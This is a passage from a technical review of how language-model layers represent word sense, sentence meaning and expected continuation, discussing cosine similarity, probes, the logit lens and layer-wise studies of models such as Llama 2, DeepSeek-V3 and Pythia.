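| Llama 2, text once | The word | About 12 | 0.4 | 62.9% |
| Llama 2, text twice | The word in the second copy | About 7 | 0.2 | 68.4% |
| Llama 2, prompt | The final colon | About 20 | 0.6 | 69.2% |
| BERT-large, text once | The word | About 22 | 0.9 | 71.0% |

Llama 2's accuracy at the word itself rose in the lower layers and then fell, while its accuracy at the colon tended to keep rising with depth. Zhu Liu and colleagues concluded that the lower layers represent the sense of the current word and the higher layers shift to predicting the next one. BERT is trained to restore the token at the same position, so its higher layers don't need to make that shift.

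They checked this by taking the activation one token before the word in the second copy, where the model can already predict the word because the text has appeared once. Accuracy rose with depth at this position too. The next word is the same in both contexts, so predicting its form alone wouldn't distinguish the senses. The late-layer activations must therefore also reflect something about how the text uses the word.

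The best layer for word sense in a single model ranged from about a fifth of the way through to nearly two-thirds, depending on the position. At the colon, the model is about to express the word's sense, so the meaning and the expected continuation coincide. Higher layers do represent word sense, but at the positions where predicting the next token requires it.

The exact layer numbers deserve less weight than the shape of the curves. The accuracies in the table come from activations that the team standardized to reduce the component they all share. Without this step, accuracy for the repeated text was 64.6% instead of 68.4%, and the best layer for the single text was about 6 instead of about 12. The best cut-off also varied by layer. For the repeated text, it was 0.95 at the start of the network and 0.25 at layer 8, so a cosine of 0.5 would have counted as a different sense at the start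 but the same sense at layer 8.

The study covered only English and two models, BERT and Llama 2, the latter from 2023. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives figures for more models, though most are no newer than Llama 2. Its cosine-based score falls as a model separates a word's senses more clearly. In the 40-layer version of Llama 2, the score was 0.91 at layer 0, 0.26 at layer 10 and 0.46 at layer 15, so the senses were again most distinct about a quarter of the way through. Pythia 12B, another left-to-right model, had its lowest reported score at layer 15 of 36.

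The older models in the same study fit the training explanation less well. GPT-2 predicts the next token, as Llama 2 does, but its score was lowest (best) at the last layer reported, and a larger version of GPT-2 scored lowest at layer 23 of 24. ELECTRA sees the whole sentence, as BERT does, but it separated senses best halfway through, and its score rose from 0.25 there to 0.54 by the end. Next-token training may favour the best separation coming early in large models, but it doesn't guarantee it.

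Evidence from newer models comes mainly from probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. *I have been poking around with LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Llama 3.2 3B short texts such as "An apple" and trained probes to read properties of the object, such as whether it is edible. These probes worked best at layers 2 to 7 of 28, while probes for relations between two items worked best at layers 8 to 12. Rizwan and colleagues' word-sense probes on Gemma 3 also did better in early layers than at mid-depth. These results agree with an early peak for single words, though probes are weaker evidence about similarity than cosines are.

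### Sentence meaning

The meaning of a whole sentence becomes prominent later. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied it in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They collected about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words. For each, a chatbot wrote a paraphrase with a different structure and a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For "We must carefully observe the rules", the paraphrase was "The rules must be followed with care" and the twin was "We can barely see the stars".

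Their measure of similarity isn't the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase. It tests whether the paraphrases are arranged in the same way as the originals. For each original, they found the nearest other original and then checked how near the two corresponding paraphrases were to each other, as a rank: 1 if they were nearest neighbours, 2 if one other paraphrase was nearer, and so on. They then did the same in the other direction. If r is the average of all these ranks and N is the number of sentences, the measure is

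similarity = 1 − 2r/N

If the two arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the similarity is 0. If nearest neighbours always correspond, the average rank is 1 and the similarity is almost 1. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of 300, which is much better than the chance value of 1,000 but far from the perfect value of 1.

Paraphrase similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly fell only at the last layer. Similarity between syntax twins changed much less with depth. It stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the team concatenated the activations of the last six tokens, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. As a baseline, shuffled pairs had a similarity of about 0 at every layer.

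Averaging lowered the similarity of syntax twins but raised that of paraphrases. An average loses word order, which is much of what syntax twins have in common. Paraphrases usually differ in word order, so averaging removes less of what they share. The choice of pooling therefore affects how much meaning seems to matter at a layer. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in Llama-based models. Probes that identified a drug group's meaning class from the sum of its tokens' activations were almost perfect, while probes on single tokens did substantially worse. A sum and an average give the same cosine similarity because the two vectors differ only in length.

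To test whether shared meaning caused the high similarity in central layers, Acevedo and colleagues removed it. They translated each sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish and averaged the activations of the translations. What the translations have in common should survive this averaging, while the features of each language should largely cancel. If x is the vector for an English sentence and t is the average for its translations, the version of x with t removed is

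x′ = x − (x · t / |t|²) t

The subtracted term is the part of x that points along t, so x′ is perpendicular to t. Paraphrase similarity dropped sharply after this step, mostly in the central layers. It dropped less when the team instead removed the average for another sentence's translations. No English text went into t, so shared English wording probably doesn't explain the drop. For syntax twins, removing the translation average had about the same effect as removing a random one, which suggests that the model represents sentence structure largely separately from this component.

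The reverse was less clear. Removing the average of sentences with the same structure lowered the similarity of paraphrases, though by less than removing the translation average did. But in a second test, which did use cosine similarity, the same step helped. The team ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine with each original and recorded how often the right one was in the top three, giving the result for the best layer:

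| Removed from the original sentence | Right paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
| Average of its own translations | 66% |
| Average of another sentence's translations | 83% |
| Average of sentences with the same structure | 90% |

The improvement may occur because a wrong candidate can score well by having a similar structure to the original, and removing the structural component takes away this advantage. The neighbourhood measure includes no wrong candidates of this kind, and it ignores any constant difference between the originals and the paraphrases. A high value therefore doesn't show that a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence that reuses its words, which is the harder test that matched triples provide.

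Sentence meaning also accounts for only part of an activation. After subtracting the component common to all sentences, the translation average and the structure average together made up at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in the central layers. The structural share was larger in the first layers and the translation share in the central ones, much as in the toy example. Unlike the toy vectors, these vectors also had an unexplained part, which was larger than either share.

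The smaller Qwen2 7B gave similar results. In Gemma 3 12B, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point in the network.

### Meaning held fixed while the tokens change

Researchers can change the tokens in computer code without changing its meaning at all, because the programming language defines what each program does. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) rewrote Java and Python programs using 24 rules. Six changed the style of names, such as "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst", and 18 added spaces that the language ignores. An added space can completely change the tokens. One tokenizer splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but splits ". factorial" into "." and " factorial".

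In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, they computed the cosine between the activation at the last token of each changed stretch and the corresponding activation in the original program. The average cosine was close to 0 at the input, rose in the early layers, stayed high through most of the network and fell again at the last layer. The common account predicts this pattern when meaning stays the same and form changes.

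Two rules were exceptions. Similarity stayed low even in the middle layers when the rewrite put a space between a pair of empty brackets, or between a closing bracket and a dot. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats the two versions as semantically different. In public code on GitHub, the spaced versions occur about a thousandth as often as the usual ones, and they are the rarest of the forms the team counted. The model may have seen too few examples to learn that the space makes no difference.

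A large component shared by all middle-layer activations doesn't explain the high scores, because it would have made the two rare forms score high too. But the code before the changed stretch is nearly the same in both versions, so some of the similarity may come from this shared context rather than the meaning of the rewritten part. The remaining differences also sometimes affected the output, as rewrites that changed this model's input tokens changed whether its answer was correct in about 6% of cases.

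Translating a prompt also changes the surrounding context. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 32B and Bloom 7.1B the same exam questions in English, Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. They averaged the activations over each prompt and computed the cosine between the English version and each translation. Qwen3's scores were stable from layer 6 to layer 55 of 64, staying near 0.99 for Spanish and French, at 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. Bloom's scores were 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers but fell to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi by the end of the network.

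A cosine of 0.99 between averaged activations isn't necessarily high. In the toy calculation, averages from unrelated texts scored 0.998, and the main analysis in *LINGUAMAP* doesn't compare the translations with unrelated prompts. Exam questions also share a format, whatever their topic. The sharp rise in the first few layers could therefore reflect a growing common component as well as meaning taking up a larger share of the activations. The drop at the end is easier to interpret, because translations share their meaning but need different next tokens.

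Acevedo and colleagues made the missing comparison in other models. They also measured similarity between English sentences and their translations, using the measure for which shuffled pairs score 0, and the curve closely followed the one for paraphrases. Translations scored slightly higher than paraphrases. They don't explain why, but they had asked the chatbots for loose paraphrases and faithful translations, so the translations may have been closer in meaning.

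### Whether the middle layers are best

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of layers, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection for judging vectors that represent texts. The tasks included classifying texts, clustering them and reranking search results. The models were the left-to-right models Pythia and Llama 3; BERT; Mamba, which processes text without attention; and LLM2Vec, a set of left-to-right models adapted for comparing texts.

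In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had found a gain of at least 2% in a smaller comparison of three models. Picking the best of many intermediate layers after seeing their scores favors them over the single last layer. This could explain some of the smaller gains, but hardly one of 16 points.

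This seems to conflict with the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found at 40 to 60% of the depth, partly because the two studies compare different things. Skean and colleagues compare intermediate layers with the last layer, whereas a dip is lower than the layers on either side. Suppose a model scores 60 at a quarter of its depth, 55 at half, 62 at three quarters and 50 at the end. The halfway layer scores five points higher than the last layer, but it is also the bottom of a dip.

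The word "middle" adds to the confusion because it can cover most of a model's depth. In *LINGUAMAP*, the stable middle stretch of Qwen3 runs from 9% to 86% of the depth, which would include the whole dip and the layer where Llama 2 did best on word sense with a single copy of the text. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that studies of layers also differ in what they measure, from the accuracy of a probe to the similarity between whole layers or the shape of the space they form. These measures needn't peak at the same depth.

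The choice of tasks probably matters too. Skean and colleagues name three kinds of task, and Rizwan and colleagues found no dip in two of them, clustering and reranking. An average over 32 tasks could hide a dip in the rest. Clustering mostly rewards grouping texts by topic, which doesn't require a vector to distinguish a bank that raised its rates from one that cut them. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't specifically test word sense either.

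Pooling is a less convincing explanation because the dip appeared with averaged activations, and Acevedo and colleagues also averaged activations when they found that paraphrase similarity was highest in the central layers. They used only the last three tokens of short sentences, which may matter, but they got similar patterns when they joined the activations instead of averaging them. However, pooling helps explain why word sense and sentence meaning peak at different depths, since the word-sense study used the activation at a single word and the sentence-meaning study combined several activations.

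The models differ. Rizwan and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and an embedding model built on it. Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrase similarity in Gemma 3 12B peaked early and then fell to a minimum. The two teams used different sentences and measures, but both found weak sentence meaning inside the same family of models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2 7B showed no such minimum, and Skean and colleagues didn't report on Gemma.

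A deeper disagreement concerns compression. Skean and colleagues measure it by how evenly the activations of a text's tokens spread over different directions. If pᵢ is the share of their total squared length that lies along direction i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This entropy is 0 if all the activations lie along one direction, and log k if they spread evenly over k directions. In Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed high. Skean and colleagues argue that the drop helps because the model discards irrelevant detail and keeps what the tasks need. *Does Representation Matter?* supports this with a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and scores on a multiple-choice exam across the later layers of Llama 3 8B, so the layers with lower entropy, which are more compressed, tended to do better. But most of the models in which Rizwan and colleagues found worse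 performance at mid-depth were also compressed there.

These results may be compatible because low entropy can arise in more than one way. A model could drop details of wording and keep the meaning, which would make the activations for paraphrases more alike. Entropy would also fall if a few very large numbers dominated each activation, as in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the cosine would then depend little on meaning. Acevedo and colleagues limited extreme values before measuring distances, which may have helped reveal shared meaning in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3. Gemma 3's minimum remained after this step, so very large values are unlikely to be its only cause.

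## Shared expected continuation: what late layers group together

In several models, the activations of translations or paraphrases become less alike at the last layer. A left-to-right model uses the last layer's activation to predict the next token, and texts with the same meaning can have different likely next tokens. According to the common account, late layers also give unrelated texts similar activations when those texts share an expected continuation.

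### From the last activation to a prediction

Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector as well as an input vector. The output vectors together form the output matrix, and the model multiplies the last activation by this matrix to score every token as a possible continuation. If h is the last activation at a position and w_v is the output vector of token v, then

score(v) = w_v · h

p(v) = exp(score(v)) / Σ exp(score(u))

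where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. (Most models rescale h first, a step that these formulas omit.) A token scores higher the more closely its output vector points in the direction of h, and the longer that vector is.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. If y is that token, its probability rises fastest when h moves in the direction

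w_y − Σ p(v) w_v

The second term is the average output vector, weighted by the model's probabilities. The activation therefore moves towards the output vector of the right token and away from those of the wrong tokens to which the model gave high probability. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a form of contrastive learning, a method that trains vectors to resemble a matching item more than other items. Training moves the activations for any two contexts that precede "done" towards the same vector, even if the contexts have nothing else in common.

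Grouping by expected continuation applies most directly to the last layer. A layer's attention reads the activations that the previous layer produced at earlier positions. No layer reads the last layer's activations, so the model uses each of them only for the prediction at its own position. The model also uses activations from lower layers to compute later positions, so they have to carry information about more than the next token. Some of that extra information can remain in the running sum up to the last activation.

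### Why similar predictions allow different activations

The pull towards the output vector weakens as the prediction improves. The direction above contains w_y with a weight of 1 − p(y), which is 0.8 when the model assigns the correct token a probability of 20%, but only 0.01 when it assigns 99%. Training therefore does little to remove the differences between two contexts' activations once the model predicts the next token correctly in both.

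These differences can be large. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "done" with the output vector (1, 0) and "late" with (−1, 0).

| Pair of activations | Probability of "done" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 88% and 88% | −0.8 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 88% and 12% | 0.98 |

The two activations in the first pair are very different but lead to the same prediction, because neither output vector uses the second number. The two in the second pair have nearly the same direction but lead to opposite predictions.

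A real vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so changing an activation in nearly any direction changes some token's score, and different activations rarely give exactly the same predictions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, two different prompts almost surely have different activations at the last token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to predictions.

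The injectivity paper also tested pairs of prompts that have the same answer and differ only in a separator, such as an arrow in place of a colon. For translation prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two activations at the separator was 0.7 at the first layer, 1.6 halfway through and 4.2 at the last layer. The activations were never identical. The growing distance doesn't show that they became less similar, because activations often get longer with depth, which increases distances without changing the cosine. The proof also doesn't set a minimum size for the differences.

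*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models can give almost the same probabilities and still represent their inputs very differently.

### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied how the training objective affects what each layer represents. They trained the same six-layer network for three objectives, using the same text and starting weights. One version predicted the next token, one restored hidden tokens, and one encoded English sentences for a translation system.

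They then picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent, collected 1,000 occurrences of each, and measured how often the closest activations shared a given property. To make token identity a harder test, they added 9,000 occurrences of similar words for each of the 100, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". About 10% of neighbours would then have the same token by chance.

Another property was a grammatical tag that records what a word combines with on each side. The tag for "ate" can specify a subject on the left and an object on the right. Like the neighbouring tokens, such a tag can be split into a part about the text before the word and a part about the text after it.

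| Property | Left-to-right model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Falls with depth | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Neighbouring tokens | The left one matters less with depth and the right one more | Matter more up to layer 2, then less |
| Grammatical tag | The left part becomes important first, then gives way to the right part | Matters less in the higher layers |

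Position in the sentence also mattered less with depth in both models. In the translation network, the effect of token identity fell much less, and position still had a noticeable effect at the last layer. That network passes its activations to a second network that writes the German or French sentence, so it doesn't have to predict a token from them.

The models differ mainly in how they treat the current token's identity. The left-to-right model loses information about the current token as it forms a prediction of the next one. The masked model has to output the token at the current position, so its top layers recover information about that token. In a further test, Voita and colleagues looked only at positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one, so the masked model's input and correct output differed. Information about the input token fell with depth, while information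 about the original token rose.

"Late layers track the next token" is therefore a claim about models trained to predict the next token. For both models, the claim would be that late layers track the token the model has to output at that position. Of the two, only the masked model also uses the words to the right. But the translation network uses them too and showed no recovery, so access to the whole sentence isn't enough to explain the recovery.

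Voita and colleagues found the same pattern with different languages, amounts of data and starting weights, though all their networks were small by current standards. Their counts measure which properties determine the closest neighbours, not which information a model has erased. Li and Subramani's probes, for example, could still identify most dictionary words at the last layer of GPT-2 XL.

### How closely contexts gather

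In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) studied the last layer of 230 left-to-right models trained on simple children's stories. They grouped the activations by the token that actually came next and compared the spread within each group with the distance between the groups' averages. The spread became smaller relative to that distance as models grew and trained for longer, but the groups never shrank to single points.

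The collapse can't be complete because the same text can have different next tokens. More than half the stories began with "Once upon a time", and three-quarters of these continued with a comma. A left-to-right model has the same activation after "time" in all of them, so that activation belongs to several groups. The models were also small, with at most 205 million parameters, and had to separate more than 29,000 tokens using 64 to 1,024 numbers per activation.

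*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes contexts with the same next token as clustering around that token's output vector. Wu and Papyan's results support the claim that these contexts cluster, but not that they cluster around the output vector, because the clusters' averages didn't align more closely with the output vectors in larger models. The score formula doesn't require this alignment. A token becomes likely by scoring higher than other tokens, so the best direction for h also depends on their output vectors.

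*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines what happens to meaning when training on an artificial language continues far longer than usual. In its simplest experiment, each input contained an arbitrary number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". The model had to predict one of eight labels, in this case "red circle". After 30 passes through the data, last-layer activations for red circles resembled those for red squares because they shared a colour. After 10,000 passes, this similarity was weaker, and the activations mainly reflected whether two inputs had the same label. Grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, while similarity of meaning could remain visible in earlier layers.

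Large language models normally train on the same text far fewer than 10,000 times, so they probably stay far from this end state. Their contexts can also have several possible continuations. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "San Francisco is famous for its", which could be followed by "skyscrapers", "beaches" or "restaurants". Another context becomes similar to this one when both allow some of the same next words. Texts with similar meanings often allow similar continuations, so training on next tokens can itself group texts by meaning.

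### Different sentences with the same likely ending

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the opposite effect with two sentences. In one, a merger has won approval and the chief executive says that the deal was "done". In the other, a patient is stable and the surgeon says that the procedure was "done". Just before the last word, both sentences could end with the same few words, such as "done", "complete" or "successful". The last activations may therefore be close even though one sentence is about a company and the other about a hospital.

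This is an illustration, not a measurement. Shared wording could produce the same result, since both contexts end in "was" and have almost the same structure. "Happy birthday to" and "How are" would be a better pair, because both lead to "you" but end in different tokens.

The paper's main experiment tests whether late activations represent whole texts well. The table gives average scores on 14 tasks, including clustering, search, and rating how similar two sentences are.

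| Vector for the text | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, last layer | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Weighted average over tokens, last layer | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Average over tokens and several late-middle layers | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Last token, after a prompt asking for the meaning in one word | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| Average of attention values | 52.3 | 51.6 |

Attention values, the vectors that attention copies from one position to later ones, did best without any prompt. This fits the idea that the last activation is too specialised in predicting the next token. In a direct test, probes predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately from activations than from attention values.

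But specialisation doesn't explain all the scores. In Llama 2, averaging activations from layers 20 to 27 of 32 did no better than using the last token at the last layer, and a weighted average at the last layer beat both. Pooling therefore mattered at least as much as depth in that model. The weighted average may have beaten the last token because it includes a prediction from every position, and most of these predictions are of words that appear in the text itself.

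With the one-word prompt, a next-token prediction can also be a good guide to meaning. The prompt makes the expected next token a summary of the sentence, so sentences with similar meanings should have similar predictions. On one sentence-similarity benchmark, the prompt raised the last token's score from 46 to 75 in Llama 2 and from 29 to 68 in Qwen3.

### When the final prediction takes shape

If late layers form the prediction, their activations should come to resemble those of the last layer. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested this in eight models by comparing each layer with the last on three measures: the cosine between their activations, the cosine between their output scores, and the number of tokens shared between their ten most likely. They obtained scores for intermediate layers by applying the output matrix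 to those layers' activations.

In Llama 2 7B, similarity to the last layer rose early and fairly smoothly. In newer models such as Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models, it stayed low or moderate through most of the network and rose sharply near the end. Training seems to contribute to this late rise. Early in the training of Pythia 12B, similarity to the last layer rose almost linearly with depth, but by the end of training it had a low plateau in the middle layers. Further training to follow instructions also delayed the rise in Qwen3 4B.

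Two models did not fit the pattern. In Qwen2 7B, the cosine between the scores was low or negative at most layers, although the likely tokens began to overlap with the final ones later in the network. In GPT-OSS 20B, the cosine between the scores was high throughout, but the ten most likely tokens kept changing. Wei and colleagues conclude that this model's overall probabilities settle early and that later changes are small adjustments among tokens with similar probabilities.

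The cosine between two sets of scores doesn't reliably show how similar their probabilities are, though, because adding the same number to every score changes the cosine but not the probabilities. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the scores (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a cosine of 0.995, but the first token has a probability of 73% with the first set and 27% with the second.

To avoid relying on the cosine alone, the team also measured accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. They stopped each model at the first layer whose scores were similar enough to the final ones, a rule that requires knowing the final scores in advance. They chose the cut-off so that accuracy fell by no more than about five percentage points. On average, GPT-OSS 20B could skip 7% of its layers and Llama 2 7B could skip 5%, while the four other models listed could skip less than 1%. A different stopping rule might allow more,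 but the results suggest that these models' predictions often settle only in the last few layers.

These comparisons follow one position through the network, so they show when its activation comes to resemble its final form. They don't show whether two contexts with the same prediction have neighbouring activations at a given layer, which Voita and colleagues measured.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

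Applying the output matrix to an intermediate layer's activation, as in the previous experiment, is a common technique called the logit lens. It shows which tokens the model would predict if that activation were the final one. This makes some sense because the activation is a running sum, so it may already contain part of the final prediction. But training fits the output matrix to the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same expectation in different directions.

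Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, applied the technique to three small, older models: GPT-2, Pythia 160M and the masked model RoBERTa. At the last layer, GPT-2 and Pythia gave very similar probabilities to the words people used to complete sentences, with a correlation of 0.92. But the readings for these words changed gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, and sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

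The team also counted how many of the top ten predictions at each layer were real words. For a sentence about what Easter Island's ecosystem was suffering from, Pythia's layer 2 gave mostly strings of brackets and dollar signs, while its last layer gave words such as "climate" and "disease". Across about 2,400 text openings, the share of real words in Pythia started very low, rose, and levelled off around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, the share started high, fell in the middle layers and rose again. In GPT-2, it stayed fairly high, dropped just before the last layer and then recovered.

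One likely reason is that GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same vectors for input and output, while Pythia has separate ones. An early activation in Pythia still consists largely of an input vector, which training never fitted to the output matrix. A comparison of three models that differ in several ways can't confirm this explanation, but the result makes readings from early layers hard to interpret. When the logit lens gives brackets at layer 2, that doesn't show that Pythia predicts brackets there, or that it has no prediction. Two contexts could also share an expected continuation at a middle layer without the logit lens revealing it.

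### Two hard cases

"For lunch she ate a" and "For lunch she ate an" mean the same thing, but almost no word can follow both. "Sandwich" fits the first and "apple" the second. If sharing a continuation means giving probability to the same tokens, these contexts share almost none. Their last activations could still be fairly similar, because the cosine depends on the tokens' output vectors as well as their probabilities. Both contexts should favour food, and the vectors for different foods may point in similar directions. Translations are a harder test because the words that follow belong to different languages. In Bloom, the activations for English and Arabic versions of the same questions became much less similar by the end of the network.

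The opposite case is a pair of unrelated texts that are both likely to be followed by a full stop, such as "The surgeon closed the wound" and "Our flight leaves at noon". With the toy model's late-layer weights, a pair that shares only its predicted next token has a cosine of 0.7, while a pair that shares only its meaning has 0.2. A nearest-neighbour search on the first sentence would therefore rank the sentence about the flight above a paraphrase with a different predicted next token.

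Two sentences can have the same most likely next token but different predictions overall. Suppose the model assigns 50% to a full stop, 30% to "with" and 20% to "and" after the surgeon sentence, and 50% to a full stop, 30% to "from" and 20% to "and" after the flight sentence. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token gives an overlap of 70%. If the model assigned 95% to the full stop in both cases, the overlap would be at least 95%. Experimenters should therefore match whole distributions, not just the top token.

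Activations can still reflect differences in meaning even when their predictions closely match. Zhu Liu and colleagues compared Llama 2's activations in pairs of texts, one token before the same next word, and found that later layers separated that word's senses better than earlier layers did.

A matched triple could test how much shared meaning and shared prediction each count. The anchor would be "The surgeon closed the wound". "Our flight leaves at noon" has the same prediction, while "The wound was closed by the" has nearly the same meaning but leads to "surgeon" or "doctor". The last tokens are all different, so shared form can't decide the result. If the common account is right, the unfinished sentence about the wound should be closer to the anchor in the middle layers, and the sentence about the flight should be closer in the final layers. The test would have to use the activation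 at the last token, because an average would mix in the predictions from every earlier position.

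## Whether depth alone tells you what a similarity score means

Building matched triples like the one about the surgeon takes work, and anyone who trusts the common account might skip this step and go by the layer number. If two sentences have a high cosine similarity halfway through the network, they would conclude that the sentences have similar meanings. Written out as an argument, this inference has three premises and a conclusion:

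1. At each depth, one property dominates what the activations carry: word form in early layers, meaning in middle layers and expected continuation in late layers.
2. The property that dominates the activations determines their cosine similarity.
3. The properties come in the same order in every model and for every kind of text.

Therefore, a high score at a given depth shows that two items share the property that dominates there.

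The toy calculation shows how far one property has to dominate. Suppose that a property accounts for a share D of an activation's squared length, after the experimenter has removed the component common to all activations, and that a pair's similarity in this property is s. The other parts can add at most 1 − D to the cosine, so

cos ≤ D s + (1 − D), which gives s ≥ (cos − (1 − D)) / D

At the toy middle layer, meaning has a share of 0.6, so everything else can add at most 0.4 to the cosine. A cosine of 0.9 therefore guarantees a similarity in meaning of at least 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, but a cosine of 0.4 guarantees nothing. In the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues could attribute a combined total of at most about 40% of the squared length to sentence structure and to what translations share. Even if all of that were meaning, two sentences with unrelated meanings could score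 0.6 by matching in the other 60%. This is a worst case, since sentences rarely agree in everything except meaning, but it shows that knowing meaning has the largest share isn't enough to interpret a score.

### Evidence that layers specialize

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested what different layers contribute in GPT-2 and Pythia models by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two adjacent layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token. Most of the damage came from changes to the first and last few layers. Deleting the first layer made every model's predictions close to useless, while deleting a single middle layer usually made little difference.

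They propose that networks work in four stages, based on these results and on measurements of five families of left-to-right models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes for word sense do best here, but predictions are still uncertain |
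| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into likely next tokens | From about the midpoint, logit-lens predictions approach the final ones |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that no longer help | Neurons that make particular tokens less likely outnumber those that make them more likely |

The stages fit the common account well, except that they split its late layers into two groups. But the evidence for prediction ensembling and residual sharpening relies on the output matrix, which Lad and colleagues use both for the logit lens and to identify the neurons. Using this matrix can miss predictions in earlier layers.

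Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a similar change without using the output matrix. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe how nearby activations differ. For example, each point on a winding road has three coordinates in space, but one number, the distance along the road, is enough to locate it.

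The team gave five left-to-right models 20-token extracts from books, Wikipedia and other texts, and took the activation at the last token. Each model had 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In most models it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. The intrinsic dimension stayed low for shuffled text, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak probably reflects something the models learned about language.

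What the activations represented also changed at the peak. Texts that were nearest neighbours there tended to be far apart at the input. Probes for sentence length became less accurate around the start of the peak, while probes for swapped words or a word that doesn't fit the sentence reached about their best accuracy within it. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, also found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension better predicted people's brain responses to language.

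High intrinsic dimension can coexist with the compression that Skean and colleagues found in Pythia's middle layers, because the two were measured on different sets of tokens. They measured how the tokens within one text spread over different directions, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts. A few very large numbers can make the tokens within a text look compressed without removing the finer differences between texts.

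Both lines of evidence, which use different methods, suggest that most of these models move from word form towards more abstract properties in the first half of the network. This supports the order in the common account better than the claim that a single property dominates at each depth.

### Several properties in one activation

A stage describes what a layer adds, but an activation is a running sum, so cosine similarity compares everything accumulated up to that layer. An activation at layer 25 can contain both a word's sense added at layer 5 and a prediction added at layer 25. The running sum also helps explain why models can still work without a middle layer. If we skip layer 15, the input vector and everything added by layers 1 to 14 still reach layer 16.

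Later layers may cancel some of this information. Lad and colleagues suggest that neurons in the final layers delete features that earlier layers built. But the probes Cheng and colleagues trained indicate that much of the information survives. After the probes' accuracy on grammar and meaning peaked, it generally stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. Their accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and comments as toxic or not, followed the same pattern.

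Probes that detect whether a text contains particular words became much worse in the early layers, then partly recovered after the peak. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the model is preparing to output a word. Sentence length became harder to read with depth, so surface properties don't all change in the same way. A late activation can therefore carry meaning, grammar and word identity along with the expected continuation, and shared wording still affects similarity between late activations in the triples of Rizwan and colleagues.

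### Information that the cosine misses

The properties that probes find in an activation may affect the cosine by different amounts, because a probe can succeed using very little of the network. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", using only a few dozen neurons from the feedforward networks. Probes on groups of neurons that make particular tokens more likely did better than the model's average. If the signal from so few neurons makes up little of an activation's length, it will hardly affect the cosine.

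A property can also determine which activations are neighbours even when a linear probe has trouble detecting it. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the activations form four tight groups, with questions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and statements at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe separates the two types with a straight line, so it can classify at most three of the four groups correctly. Yet each activation's nearest neighbours are of its own type.

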